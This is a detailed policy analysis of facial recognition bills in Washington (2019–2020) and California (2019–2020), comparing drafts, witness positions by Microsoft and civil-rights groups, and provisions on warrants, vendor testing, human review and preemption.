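The committee also removed the ban on private lawsuits. Three days later, at the next hearing, Microsoft's Irene Plenefisch testified against the bill. Axon, which had been listed under "Other" in March, also testified against it.

The table shows how staff listed four of the participants at each hearing. A dash means that the organization did not testify.

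| Date | Text before the committee | Microsoft | Motorola Solutions | Axon | ACLU of Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 22 | SB 5376 as introduced | Support | – | – | Other |
| Feb 6 | HB 1654 as introduced | Other, but argued against it | – | – | Support |
| Feb 26 | HB 1654, first rewrite | – | Oppose | – | Support |
| Feb 27 | SB 5376, first Senate rewrite | Support | Oppose | Other | Oppose |
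| Mar 22 | SB 5376, Senate text and House draft | Support (Senate text) | – | Other | Oppose |
| Apr 6 | SB 5376, House committee version | Oppose | – | Oppose | Oppose |

Microsoft kept supporting the bill after the Senate weakened the consent rule and opposed it after the House tightened the rules. That looks bad for a company that had called for regulation, but the House had also rewritten the rest of the privacy bill and exposed companies to lawsuits, so facial recognition was not the only possible reason for Microsoft's opposition. Its objection to the testing rule also had some merit, because "no variation" is stricter than the standard in HB 1654 and few if any systems could have met it. Opponents called the House version an effective ban, which was fair for many private uses.

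Microsoft's account, published on April 29, is less clear than the witness lists. *Our support for meaningful privacy protection through the Washington Privacy Act* (2019) says the company was "supportive of the House's efforts to move the bill forward" and that stakeholders on all sides had warned against the changes. It does not mention that Microsoft testified against the resulting bill. It also says the House provisions would have blocked even responses to an imminent terrorist threat when there was no time to get a court order. But the version the ITED committee approved had an exception for emergencies involving imminent danger or a risk of death. Microsoft may have meant one of the other House drafts, but it did not say which.

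The same post accurately cites the Future of Privacy Forum's letter as praising the bill's risk assessments, but it does not mention that the group had declared itself neutral on the bill.

### The closed talks

The Appropriations Committee kept the bill alive on April 9 by replacing all of its provisions with a statement of good intentions. Its leaders then needed a text that both chambers could pass. Microsoft, Amazon, the cable company Comcast and the Association of Washington Business were the four outside participants in the negotiations. *Seeking compromise on data privacy, Dems found controversy* (Cornfield, 2019) reports that they met with seven legislators five times in three days. None of the consumer, civil rights or police groups that had opposed the Senate's bill were there. Emails that the ACLU provided to Government Technology support this account of who was invited.

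Shankar Narayan of the ACLU accused the companies of seizing a chance to regulate themselves as loosely as possible. Carlyle replied, in Biometric Update's *Advocacy groups slam closed-door negotiations with big tech*, that he was still meeting privacy advocates, including the ACLU. Both statements can be true, but meeting a senator separately does not necessarily give advocates a role in drafting the text.

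Amazon's place in the talks does not change its grade, because an invitation shows that a company had access but doesn't show what it asked for. A firm might join the talks to strengthen a bill, weaken it or stop it. The drafts would be better evidence, and some got out because Representative Zack Hudgins, who chaired the ITED committee, kept sending the language under discussion to interested outsiders.

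By April 16 there were two drafts, one from the governor's office and one from the House. In a joint statement (ACLU of Washington, 2019), six groups, including the ACLU of Washington and the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, said they strongly preferred the House draft and opposed the governor's, which they considered similar to the Senate's bill. In March, some of these groups had urged legislators to reject an earlier House draft, so their entries, like Microsoft's, need version numbers.

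The House did not vote on either draft before its deadline at 5 p.m. on April 17, and the bill died. Cornfield reported that many members of both parties thought the Senate's protections and penalties were too weak, and that facial recognition was unacceptable to many House Democrats. Senator Guy Palumbo, a co-sponsor, blamed people who had held out for a perfect bill. In 2020 Washington's legislators took up government use of facial recognition again in a separate bill, Senate Bill 6280.

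## Comparing the endorsed bill with its rival: Washington State, 2020

In January 2020, two Democrats in Washington's legislature introduced bills on facial recognition. Senator Joe Nguyen's Senate Bill 6280, which Microsoft endorsed, proposed safeguards. Representative Debra Entenman's House Bill 2856, which the ACLU of Washington endorsed, proposed a moratorium. Washington's legislators work part-time, and Nguyen was also a program manager at Microsoft. Entenman's bill did not become law, but Nguyen's did after legislators rewrote it several times. The drafts can be compared to measure how far the rules Microsoft endorsed were from the ones its critics wanted.

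### What each bill would have allowed

Three ordinary uses of facial recognition show how the two bills differ. A detective searches a mugshot database with a still from a shop camera. A supermarket enrolls the faces of suspected shoplifters. A county office checks new applicants for food aid against photos of existing clients to catch people who apply twice.

Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2856* (2020) would have stopped all three until July 1, 2023. It would have barred state and local agencies from obtaining or using facial recognition, or any information derived from it, and kept such information out of court. Businesses could not have operated the technology in places open to the public, such as shops, restaurants and hospitals. Anyone an agency or business illegally subjected to it could have sued for at least $1,000 per violation. The definition covered software meant to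 judge a person's mood or dangerousness as well as software that identifies people. Entenman's bill had a fixed end date, unlike the 2019 moratorium bill, whose end depended on a test that vendors might never have passed.

The Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill 6280* (2020) would have allowed all three uses. The detective needed no warrant, because the bill required one only for ongoing surveillance of a "specified individual" and expressly excluded single searches. The bill didn't cover the supermarket because it applied only to government agencies. The county office could deny food aid because of a face match as long as the decision was subject to meaningful human review. An agency had to publish an "accountability report" on the system and its intended use at least 90 days before starting, and it had to hear public comments. The bill gave nobody the power to reject the report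 or the right to sue.

Both bills also set up a task force to recommend further rules. Entenman's had 15 seats for advocacy groups and two for companies that sold or used the technology, while Nguyen's had two for advocacy groups and three for companies.

### The witness lists

Nguyen's bill had its first hearing on January 15, a day after he introduced it. Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report SB 6280* (2020) lists two witnesses in favor, Nguyen himself and Ryan Harkins of Microsoft. Wired's account of the hearing, reposted by MacSurfer as *Microsoft Looms Over the Privacy Debate in Its Home State*, describes the two Microsoft employees facing each other, one at the witness table and the other on the dais.

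Nguyen told Wired that he acted out of concern about misuse and that his job had nothing to do with it. He said he met with Facebook, Google, Amazon and Apple as well as Microsoft. His employment is a reason to read the bill closely, but it doesn't show who wrote it. The wording is better evidence, because Wired found that the facial recognition provisions in Nguyen's bill and in a companion privacy bill mostly matched what Brad Smith had suggested in 2018, clearly so in the court order rule for following a specified individual.

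Entenman's bill had its hearing on January 31. According to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 2856* (2020), the ACLU of Washington supported it, and Axon, Motorola Solutions, the Washington Association of Sheriffs and Police Chiefs, and the Association of Washington Business opposed it. Microsoft did not testify.

The table shows how staff recorded the main participants at each hearing. A dash means that the organization did not testify.

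| Organization | SB 6280, Senate committee, Jan 15 | HB 2856, House committee, Jan 31 | SB 6280, House committee, Feb 26 | SB 6280, House Appropriations, Feb 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Support | – | Support | Other |
| ACLU of Washington | Oppose | Support | Oppose | – |
| Sheriffs and police chiefs | Oppose | Oppose | Oppose | – |
| Motorola Solutions | Oppose | Oppose | – | – |
| Axon | Other | Oppose | – | – |
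| Security Industry Association | – | – | Oppose | – |

Microsoft has to be listed as "silent" on House Bill 2856. The company had argued against a similar moratorium a year earlier and very likely disliked this one, but a position on one bill can't be assumed to apply to another. Axon, for example, stayed neutral on the safeguards bill but opposed the moratorium.

Entenman's committee approved her bill on February 4 by 9 votes to 0. In a letter ten days later, posted by the Consumer Federation of America as *PASS HB 2856 Face Surveillance Moratorium* (2020), a coalition of advocacy groups urged the full House to pass it. Two Republicans who had voted for the moratorium, Matt Boehnke and Luanne Van Werven, voted against the House committee's version of Nguyen's bill later that month. So a moratorium was easier to pass in this committee than a set of conditions. The full House might still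 have rejected the moratorium, which never became law.

### Why the opponents objected

According to Biometric Update's *Washington state restricts facial recognition use with passage of Microsoft backed law*, the ACLU and the sheriffs opposed Nguyen's bill for essentially opposite reasons.

The police chiefs told senators that the warrant rule was unnecessary because nobody can expect privacy in public. This argument is stronger for a brief look at a passer-by than for weeks of tracking. The *Carpenter* ruling, on which Smith had based his court order proposal, protected phone location records even though phones travel mostly through public places. But the case did not involve cameras, so it did not rule out the police chiefs' argument. Opponents also complained that the reporting rules would deter agencies from using the technology, though the rules may well have been meant to do so in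 doubtful cases.

Motorola, which sells surveillance systems with facial recognition to customers including schools, told the Senate committee that the warrant requirement was too onerous. This was the strictest rule in the bill and the one Smith had asked for most firmly. Motorola was therefore opposing a clause that another vendor had helped to popularize.

Axon, whose concerns were narrower, wanted to be sure that outside testing would not expose private data or trade secrets. "Other" witnesses asked whether the bill conflicted with the state's body camera law.

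Jake Parker of the Security Industry Association, a trade group for makers of security equipment, joined the opposition at the House hearing. Staff did not attribute the industry arguments to him, but he was the only industry witness among the opponents. One argument was that not all facial recognition is surveillance, so the bill should not cover people who choose to use their face to enter a government building. The other was that small developers should be able to satisfy the testing clause by entering NIST's tests, because they often write software only for government customers and have no public version for outsiders to test. The first request seems reasonable, because verifying a willing person carries little risk to anyone else. The second is harder to judge because of the testing clause itself.

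The ACLU and its allies objected, as they had to Smith's proposals, that the bill took the technology's use for granted. One opponent at the House hearing compared facial recognition to plutonium, which is extremely dangerous but has a few good uses. Defense lawyers argued that a face match creates confirmation bias. Critics also thought the bill covered process at length but barely addressed rights. It did not limit reuse of the data or penalize agencies that failed to file a report.

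### Five versions in two months

The Senate committee rewrote the bill on January 23, addressing Axon's concerns almost point by point. Vendors would not have to disclose proprietary data or do anything that increased the risk of cyberattacks, and police would have to follow the existing law on body camera recordings. On the Senate floor in February, members made it harder to get permission for ongoing surveillance by requiring probable cause to suspect the person of a felony. They also raised the number of advocates on the task force from two to eight, according to the Association of Washington Cities (2020), which represents city governments. The Senate passed the bill 30 to 18.

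The House committee changed much more. Its text, in Washington State Legislature's *ESSB 6280* (2020), required a warrant for "any surveillance," which it defined to include a single identification. The detective would have needed a judge's approval to search the mugshot database, even in an emergency. Agencies would also have needed two approvals from an elected body, one for the plan to use facial recognition and one for the accountability report. That body would have been the city council for a city department and the legislature for a state agency.

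Some of this was too broad. The text counted creating a facial template as surveillance, so a city that let employees open a door with a face scan would apparently have needed a warrant to enroll them. Two days earlier, the Security Industry Association had asked for an exemption that would have solved this, but the committee did not add it. The Association of Washington Cities also objected to suspending existing programs until they complied, and to reports it considered duplicates (*Changes to facial recognition legislation require suspension of existing programs*, 2020).

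On March 6 Entenman persuaded the House to replace the committee's text with her own. Her version of Washington State Legislature's *ESSB 6280* (2020) left out the pause she had proposed in January but kept her moratorium bill's rules for businesses and right to sue. A business would have had to post a notice, get a customer's consent before enrolling her face, keep facial recognition results from police unless they had a warrant or an exception applied, and let outsiders test the software. A customer could have sued a business for the greater of her actual losses or $7,500 per violation. A supermarket that enrolled 1,000 people without their consent would have owed at least $7.5 million if all of them sued. People suing a government agency could have sought only a court order and legal fees.

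Entenman's version also softened the committee's text in places. It added an emergency exception to the warrant rule and let police search for missing children without a warrant. It moved approval of state agencies' plans from the legislature to the state's Technology Services Board.

The Senate refused to accept the House's changes, and on March 10 leaders named a conference committee. Its six members included Nguyen, Entenman and Zack Hudgins, who chaired the House technology committee. They reached a first agreement on March 11. The first conference version of the Washington State Legislature's *ESSB 6280* (2020) kept the warrant for a single identification and the rules for businesses, but it dropped the right to sue and the requirement for an elected body's approval. It also let a shop enroll people without consent if the shop had probable cause to believe they had committed a crime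 in a specific incident. The shop had to keep those faces in a separate database, review it every year and let people challenge their inclusion.

The Senate declined to adopt this agreement on March 12, the last day of the session. The conference committee filed a second report with the House at 4:47 p.m. and with the Senate at 5:15 p.m., and both chambers passed it that day. The second text (Washington State Legislature, 2020) dropped the rules for businesses and applied its warrant rule only to ongoing surveillance, persistent tracking, and real-time or near-real-time identification. Nguyen's original bill had not restricted persistent tracking, which means following an unidentified face over time.

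The table follows six provisions from the bill's introduction to the governor's signature.

| Provision | As introduced, Jan 14 | House committee, Feb 28 | House floor, Mar 6 | First conference text, Mar 11 | Signed law, Mar 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warrants | For ongoing surveillance; in an emergency, within 48 hours of starting | For any surveillance, including one identification; no emergency exception | As in committee, but with exceptions for emergencies, missing children and the dead | For tracking or one identification; exceptions for emergencies, and a court order for missing or dead people | For ongoing surveillance, persistent tracking and live identification; same exceptions |
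| Approval by an elected body | None | Council, or the legislature for state agencies | Council, or a technology board for state agencies | None; agency files its documents | None; agency files its documents |
| Testing | Vendor must plan a fix if it accepts the test as valid | Same | Vendor must plan a fix whether or not it accepts the test | Same, within 90 days; testers must share data and methods | Same |
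| Private use | Not covered | Not covered | Notice, consent, testing, human review | Same, with an exception for suspected criminals | Not covered |
| Who may sue | Nobody | Nobody | People subjected to illegal use: court orders against agencies, $7,500 or more from businesses | Nobody | Nobody |
| Existing contracts and uses | No exception | Agency must stop until it complies | Agency must stop until it complies | Exempt from reporting until renewal or extension | Exempt from reporting until renewal or extension |

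The introduced bill did not require a warrant for the detective's search, three successive drafts did, and the signed law did not. A comparison of only the introduced bill and the signed law would miss that the House voted for the warrant requirement and that the first conference committee kept it.

Press releases and news stories obscured this change. Washington State House Democrats' *House and Senate reach agreement on facial recognition rules* listed a requirement that police get a warrant or court order "for use, except in emergency situations," and GeekWire reported on signing day that police needed a warrant before using the software in investigations. Both were wrong about the most common kind of search, in which a detective compares an old photo with a mugshot database. The warrant requirement doesn't cover that search because it is neither surveillance over time nor live identification.

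### What happened to the rules for businesses

Shops dropped out of the law through changes to more than one bill. Senator Reuven Carlyle had put rules for commercial facial recognition in his 2020 version of the Washington Privacy Act, Senate Bill 6281, leaving government use to Nguyen's bill. On March 6, after adding its own business rules to Nguyen's bill, the House removed the facial recognition provisions from Carlyle's. The amendment, Washington State Legislature's *6281-S2 AMH HUDG MORI 249*, has a one-line explanation, "Removes all provisions dealing with facial recognition."

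Six days later the conference committee removed the business rules from Nguyen's bill as well. By then no other bill contained them, and the privacy act failed that year. A 2017 state law already required businesses to give notice, get consent or offer a way to prevent later use before they enrolled biometric data for commercial purposes. But like the state's rules for agencies, it excluded data from photographs, so it may not have covered much facial recognition.

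Washington's law therefore did not include even the notice in shops that Smith had asked for in 2018.

### The disputed House vote

Official documents give different counts for the House vote of March 6. Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020) lists the bill as passing the House by 41 to 56, which cannot be right, since a bill with more votes against than for fails. The Legislature's House staff put the vote at 63 to 33, as did Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020). The roll call in LegiScan's *WA SB6280* (2020) has the same numbers, with two members excused.

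The wrong numbers probably come from Carlyle's bill, which the House passed 56 to 41 on the same day, according to the legal blog Byte Back. Someone seems to have entered that vote in the wrong report with the figures reversed. The correct count is 63 to 33. The final votes on March 12 were closer, 53 to 43 in the House and 27 to 21 in the Senate.

### What the testing clause requires

Nguyen thought the independent testing clause would help people outside Washington, because a vendor that fixed a problem found there would fix it for everyone. Smith had predicted the same in 2018. Whether the prediction comes true depends on how the clause works.

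An agency that uses facial recognition must require its vendor to let outsiders test the technology through an online interface or another means the vendor chooses. The tests must be "legitimate, independent, and reasonable," but the clause does not appoint anyone to decide which tests qualify. If a test finds a material and unfair difference in performance between groups, the vendor must prepare and carry out a plan to reduce it within 90 days. The clause does not set a threshold for a material difference.

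As introduced, the bill left even more to the vendor, which had to act only if it determined, "acting reasonably," that the test was valid. The company with the most to lose from a bad result was therefore the first to judge it. Entenman's floor version deleted that condition, and the conference committee did not restore it, so the improvement became law. In exchange, testers have to share their data and methods in enough detail for the vendor to repeat the whole test. Researchers who collected photos under a promise of confidentiality might not be able to do that.

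The critics' strongest objection was that the clause lets testing happen while an agency is already using the system, so people can be harmed by misidentification before anyone finds its flaws. No one has to carry out a test, agencies do not have to supply data for one, and the law provides no money for testing.

The law does require an agency to run its own test before deploying a system for decisions with legal effects. The agency must also follow all of the developer's guidance to get good results. A police department that used Amazon's service for such decisions and ignored the company's recommended 99% threshold would arguably break the law, but it would face no penalty.

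The Security Industry Association's proposal to accept NIST tests instead of an open interface would have been cheaper for small vendors. One strength of NIST's tests is that they use photos vendors do not control. But NIST tests the algorithm a vendor submits, and the product on a police department's computers may be older or have different settings. An open interface lets a researcher test the product a vendor sells. It was also cheap for Microsoft, which already sold its service through one. Legislators could have required both but chose only the interface.

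The accountability report has a different weakness. In it, an agency must explain how it will deal with independently measured error rates above 1%, but the requirement doesn't specify which error rate, so the agency can choose the reading that suits it. If the 1% applies to false matches in a single comparison, it is far too lax, because a search of 100,000 mugshots would return about 1,000 wrong people. If it applies to a whole search, it is demanding.

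### Meaningful human review of a denied benefit

The definition of meaningful human review stayed the same from the introduced bill to the first conference text. It is "review or oversight" by one or more people who have had the required training and "have the authority to alter the decision under review." The requirement applies to decisions that grant or deny housing, insurance, jobs, health care or necessities such as food, and to decisions in criminal justice. (Senate staff left criminal justice out of their summaries, though it was in the bill text from the start.)

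Suppose the county office has photos of 500,000 existing clients and uses software that falsely matches two strangers once in 10 million comparisons. The chance that a new and honest applicant matches someone in the gallery is

$$1-(1-10^{-7})^{500{,}000} \approx 0.049.$$

Out of 10,000 honest applicants, the software would wrongly flag about 490. If 20 more people were applying twice and the software caught them all, about 96% of the flags would be wrong.

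A caseworker's review of one of the 490 meets the definition if she has completed the training, which covers what the system can and can't do and how to interpret its output, and is allowed to overrule the system. She does not have to compare the photos, check an address or a fingerprint, ask the applicant for an explanation, or write down a reason. The phrase "review or oversight" might even cover a supervisor who looks at a sample of decisions after the office has sent the denials.

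A reviewer who does compare the photos has a hard task, because the software has searched half a million faces for the closest likeness and the two pictures probably look alike. After the governor signed the bill, the ACLU of Washington wrote in a post that people tend to defer to a computer's output and that human reviewers have biases of their own. It concluded that human review was too flawed a concept to justify any consequential use of face recognition.

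That conclusion goes further than the argument supports. A stronger rule could have required an office to have evidence other than the match before denying anything, and to tell the applicant why. Many false flags would then have been easy to clear. But the act has no such rule. It requires agencies to disclose a match to criminal defendants before trial, with no equivalent for someone who has lost food aid. She could still use whatever appeal the program offered, but she might not know that a face match was the reason, and she could not sue under the act. Entenman's floor version would have let her ask a court for an order and recover her legal fees.

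Smith described the rule as stronger than it is. In Microsoft's *Finally, progress on regulating facial recognition*, published on the day of the signing, he gave the example of a potential denial of service and wrote that "a human must verify the individual's identity." The definition requires a reviewer with the power to change the decision, but it doesn't require that reviewer to verify the person's identity, though a conscientious one would.

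### Microsoft's view of each change

Microsoft supported the Senate's text on January 15 and again at the House hearing on February 26. Two days later the House committee approved its own stricter version. When the Appropriations Committee heard that version on February 29, staff recorded no one in support and listed all four witnesses, including Irene Plenefisch of Microsoft, under "Other."

The legislative staff's summary of that hearing contains several statements that could be Plenefisch's. One is that regulation with safeguards will strengthen facial recognition, which sounds like Microsoft. Another criticizes the bill for treating all police uses alike, and a third calls the warrant requirement an appropriate restriction. Either of these could also have come from the witness from the Port of Seattle or the one representing defense lawyers. The change from "Support" to "Other" therefore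 suggests that Microsoft no longer fully backed the text, but it does not show which of the new provisions the company objected to. In 2019, its position had changed to "Oppose" at the same stage.

Entenman's floor version never had a hearing, so Microsoft had no chance to testify on the business rules or the $7,500 damages, and its entry for those provisions is blank. GeekWire called the company a key lobbyist for the bill, but lobbying for a bill doesn't show what a company thinks of a particular amendment. The clearest recorded objection to the right to sue came from cities, although they would have faced only court orders and legal fees. The Association of Washington Cities' *House passes amended facial recognition bill with private right of action added* (2020) asked members to contact their legislators at once to have that right removed.

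Smith's March 31 post gives Microsoft's view of the finished law. He praised the testing clause, the reports, human review, the warrant rule and the disclosure to defendants. He also welcomed the notice that agencies must file before they begin, but did not mention that the House had wanted elected officials to approve it, or that the business rules had been removed.

The law covers most of what Smith had asked for from governments in 2018. Its surveillance rule is broader than his, since it restricts live identification and the tracking of unidentified people as well as the tracking of specified individuals. It omits the rules he wanted for private companies, such as notices in shops. Microsoft's support for the law is still consistent with its earlier calls for regulation, because Smith had argued for starting with a modest law and improving it. Judging by the drafts, however, Microsoft's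 recorded support was firmest for the versions with the fewest duties for companies, and there is no record of its position on the only version with a right to sue.

### The compromise and its critics

Entenman said in the House Democrats' announcement that "the agreement we reached is a sensible compromise" and that she was confident the bill now had adequate guardrails. Hudgins was more reserved, calling the legislation imperfect and citing reports of bias, but he said he looked forward to working with the task force on improvements.

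Governor Jay Inslee then signed the bill on March 31 but vetoed its task force. The version of the task force that Entenman and Hudgins had defended included eight seats for advocacy groups and a report due in September 2021. The ACLU of Washington complained that the veto removed "any semblance of community oversight." The bill's supporters in the legislature also lost the group that was supposed to recommend fixes to the law.

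The ACLU had opposed every version of the bill, and it kept calling for a moratorium after the signing. It acknowledged that House members had improved the bill, but thought weak rules would make the technology seem legitimate and help it spread. Entenman had shared the ACLU's starting point in January, but they reached different conclusions about whether a limited law was better than none. People who want stricter rules can reasonably disagree about that.

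The ACLU correctly objected that no one has to approve an agency's report and that the law contains no enforcement mechanism of its own. Its claim that agencies could use the technology while still writing their reports is correct only for systems already under contract. For a new system, the law requires the report first.

The ACLU also warned that agencies could scan crowds at stadiums, places of worship and street corners "without any restrictions." Scanning a crowd live to identify people would be real-time identification, which requires a warrant, an emergency or a missing person order. But the police could record the crowd and run the faces through a database later without a warrant. The surveillance section sets no minimum delay, so a warrantless search may become lawful within hours. The law bars agencies from using facial recognition to record people's exercise of free speech rights,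 which would cover many protests and religious services. A protester would have trouble enforcing this ban, though, without a right to sue.

### Checking compliance since July 2021

The main provisions took effect on July 1, 2021, about a year later than under the original bill, which would have taken effect 90 days after the session. This delay also enlarged the exemption for existing contracts. In the conference text, a system under contract on the effective date needs no notice, report or community meetings until the agency renews or extends the contract. A department that signed a long contract in June 2021 could use the system for years without publishing a notice or report. The exemption covers only the reporting section, so the rules on warrants, human review, testing and training applied to existing systems from the effective date.

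The law created no central record of agencies' compliance, and no state official has a duty to check which agencies have filed their accountability reports. Under the introduced bill and both House versions, agencies would have sent these reports to the state's technology agency, which would have posted them all in one place. The conference committee instead had agencies send them to their own city council, county council or port commission, to be posted on that body's website. It also dropped an annual report on each agency's use of the technology and known violations, which would have gone to the state privacy office under earlier versions.

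Checking compliance therefore has to start with the agencies. For each agency that uses facial recognition, a researcher would need the dates of the contract and any renewal, the notice of intent, the accountability report, and records of three community meetings. A missing report could mean a violation, an exempt contract or a federal program that the law does not cover, and a researcher could tell which only from the contract. Testing is harder to check because vendors do not have to publish the results of outside tests or their plans to fix the problems those tests find.

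Two other parts of the law produce evidence. Agencies must tell criminal defendants before trial that they used facial recognition, so defense lawyers are well placed to notice if police fail to. Judges must also report to the state court system every January on the surveillance warrants they granted or refused, so surveillance under a warrant is the only use of facial recognition in Washington that anyone must count.

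## Checking whether a state bill cancels local bans: California, 2019 to 2023

A preemption clause in a state bill can cancel a city's ban, so anyone judging a company's support for a state safeguards bill should check whether the bill contains one. This mattered in California, where San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley banned their own agencies from using facial recognition in 2019, before the legislature considered a general law.

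### The body camera ban

The legislature began with a narrow ban of its own, AB 1215, by Assemblymember Phil Ting, a San Francisco Democrat. The bill barred police from using facial recognition or other biometric surveillance with body cameras or their footage, and from asking another agency or a company to do it for them. Police could still use software to blur faces before releasing a video.

The ACLU campaigned for the bill by repeating on state legislators the test it had run on Congress. The ACLU of Southern California announced that the software matched 26 of them to other people's mugshots. California Globe named associations of police chiefs, sheriffs and peace officers among the bill's opponents. Courthouse News reported that law enforcement groups instead wanted a chance to work with cities and the technology industry on acceptable uses.

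Accounts of the debate over AB 1215 rarely mention vendors. Police groups hoped to work with the industry, but that isn't evidence of any firm's position, so the best provisional grade for Microsoft and Amazon is "silent."

The Senate gave the ban an end date of 2027 and then moved that date up to January 1, 2023, according to the Tenth Amendment Center, a group that promotes limits on federal power. LegiScan's *CA AB1215* (2019) records final votes of 22 to 15 in the Senate and 47 to 21 in the Assembly. The governor signed the bill on October 8, 2019.

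### What AB 2261 would have done in Oakland

Ed Chau, a Democrat from Monterey Park who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, introduced AB 2261 on February 14, 2020. The bill proposed safeguards for the use of facial recognition by businesses and government agencies. Its last section said that the new law "supersedes and preempts" local rules on "the development, use, or deployment" of facial recognition services. LegiScan's *Bill Text* includes this section and the later amendments.

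Unlike the preemption clause in Washington's 2019 privacy bill, Chau's clause covered use by anyone, including a city's own police.

The table shows the effect on a detective's search of mugshots for a face from shop camera footage. AB 2261's warrant rule did not cover this kind of search.

| State law | City with a ban, such as Oakland | City with no rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | Search barred | Search allowed without conditions |
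| AB 2261 as introduced | Search allowed without a warrant, with reports and training | Search allowed without a warrant, with reports and training |
| AB 2261 without the preemption clause | Search barred | Search allowed without a warrant, with reports and training |

For someone in the Oakland footage, the introduced bill would have been worse than no bill.

Chau defended statewide rules in *Facial recognition regulation*, a CalMatters commentary published the day before the bill died. He wrote that a "checkerboard ban" did not fully address discrimination and that the state could not leave the job to "a handful of forward thinking cities." He had a point, because the city bans covered only government agencies, not shops. But a state can set minimum rules everywhere without canceling stricter local ones.

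The usual business argument for uniform rules is also weak here. That argument is that a company selling in 50 cities may struggle to meet 50 sets of requirements. When a city bans its own police from using facial recognition, the company loses a potential customer but has no requirements to meet.

### The amendments

By the May 5 hearing of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Chau had agreed to remove the preemption clause. The committee's staff reasoned that local governments know best how their communities are being affected, and that a city might reasonably want to go further than the state.

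As amended, the bill did not mention local rules. California courts can find that a state law overrides a local one even without an express clause, if the legislature meant to cover the whole subject. Someone challenging a local ban could have argued that a comprehensive law on facial recognition was meant to do that. The staff wrote that the bill did not stop local governments from banning the technology. That statement would have helped a city in court, but a sentence in the statute itself would have been safer. Checking for preemption therefore means looking for a clause that protects local rules as well as for one that cancels them.

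Several other amendments made the bill stricter, and one probably did more than any other to limit private use. As introduced, the bill let a shop enroll someone's face without consent on a "reasonable suspicion" of criminal activity, roughly the standard police need to stop a person briefly. The amended text required probable cause, the standard for an arrest, and limited enrollment to people suspected of a serious offense, which for state crimes meant a felony. Since most shoplifting is a misdemeanor, a supermarket could not have enrolled an ordinary shoplifter without consent under the amended text.

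The committee also strengthened the definition of meaningful human review. The introduced bill, like Washington's law, defined it as review by a trained person with authority to alter the decision, which the staff feared would make the reviewer "more or less a rubber stamp." The amended definition required reviewers to be "ultimately responsible for making decisions based, in whole or in part," on the system's output. This made it clearer who was accountable for a bad decision, but the words "in whole" allowed a reviewer to rely on the match alone, so an employer could still have rejected an applicant without any other evidence.

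The amendment on testing helped vendors. The introduced bill required them to let outsiders test their systems, and the committee let them enter NIST's tests instead, as the Security Industry Association had proposed in Washington. California's version required vendors to submit "deployed algorithms," which partly addresses the worry that a vendor might send NIST something better than what it sells. However, under the amendment, entering the tests would satisfy "the requirements of this subdivision," which also included the duty to reduce unfair differences between groups. Read literally, the amendment would have let a vendor meet that duty by taking the test, whatever the result, though the drafters may not have intended this.

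The amended bill also added an audit of agencies by the State Auditor every two years and extended the warrant rule to police tracking a person they had not yet identified. But it appears to have dropped a duty to tell criminal defendants before trial that police had used facial recognition. The staff did not explain this change in their list of amendments. Instead, the bill required police to notify people they had tracked under a warrant, which would not have helped a defendant whom police had found with a single search.

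### One supporter

The committee's staff listed Microsoft as the only organization in support. The state's public defenders, the California State Sheriffs' Association and a coalition of more than 40 civil rights groups opposed the bill, and the Los Angeles police officers' union opposed it unless amended. As in Washington, the opponents disagreed with one another. A San Francisco Chronicle column, reprinted in Governing as *State Lawmakers Value Corporate Money Over Consumer Privacy*, mentions worries about discrimination, interference with police work, and the lack of a private right of action.

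The columnist attributed the bill's progress to money in politics but cited no payment or donation. Vinhcent Le of the Greenlining Institute, a racial equity group, called the bill "backed by Big Tech" in a commentary for CalMatters (Le, in *Facial recognition regulation*). The committee's list supports the narrower claim that one large company backed it.

It is unclear whether Microsoft endorsed the preemption clause. The staff quoted a passage from its letter that called the bill "a thoughtful approach" to balancing opportunities and risks, but the passage does not mention preemption, and the staff did not date the letter. Microsoft thanked Chau for continuing to talk to stakeholders "to improve and refine the bill," which suggests that it wrote while the text was still changing. The printed bill contained the clause until after the hearing, but Microsoft may have known that Chau planned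 to remove it.

The evidence therefore shows that Microsoft supported AB 2261, probably while the bill's official text would have canceled the city bans, but not that Microsoft asked for preemption or liked it. Its support doesn't seem to have depended on the clause either, since StateScoop's *Facial recognition bill falls flat in California legislature*, written a month after the hearing, mentions the company's lobbying for the bill and no change of position. The dated letter would be better evidence.

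Microsoft had also supported Washington's 2019 privacy bill, which had its own preemption clause. Backing both bills shows that the company did not see preemption as a reason to withhold support. If it had cared about letting communities decide for themselves, it could easily have said so in its letter.

### What the opponents feared

The civil rights coalition argued that the bill gave companies and governments "a green light" to track people and deny them economic opportunities. It wrote this early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when companies were offering face and fever scanners as health measures, and thought the money should go to public health. In Techwire's *Facial Recognition Bill Overcomes Opposition to Reach Next Committee*, Matt Cagle of the ACLU of Northern California said the bill would create "an illusion of privacy" and legitimize surveillance that would outlast the crisis.

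Some of the coalition's criticisms were accurate. ACLU of Northern California objected in *Prevent Expansion Of Facial Recognition Tech (Oppose AB 2261)* (2020) that companies could sell police a system they knew to be biased. The amended bill did not prevent this, because it required testing but set no minimum result. The group's claim that the bill placed "no meaningful restrictions" on companies and police was exaggerated, because the amended bill required a shop to get consent before enrolling a customer and, with few exceptions, barred it from turning away customers who refused.

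Chau replied that facial recognition was already in use, as his opponents said, and that Californians had no way to know about or control it. He told Techwire that a ban was not the answer, because the technology could help find missing children and trafficking victims. His committee's staff described the bill as "permitting, but severely limiting" the technology.

That description fits the rules for shops better than the rules for police. In his commentary, Chau wrote that search warrants should be a basic requirement in criminal investigations and that government use should need local approval. The bill's warrant rule was weaker than that, and agencies had to consult the public about their plans but did not need a city council vote. His leading example was an officer who found a trafficked girl by searching with a single photo, and the bill would have allowed that search without a warrant.

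The two sides compared the bill with different alternatives. The amended bill was a clear improvement on the rules in most of the state, which were almost nonexistent. The coalition, however, compared it with a statewide ban, and thought a weak law would make that ban harder to win.

### The vote and the bill's end

The committee approved AB 2261 by 8 votes to 3. Buffy Wicks, an Oakland Democrat who voted no, told Techwire that she objected to biased technology and to "the latitude afforded to companies." She would have preferred to ban commercial use unless a person explicitly opted in. The amended bill came close to such a ban for shops, but it made exceptions for serious crimes and for services that need a face scan to work.

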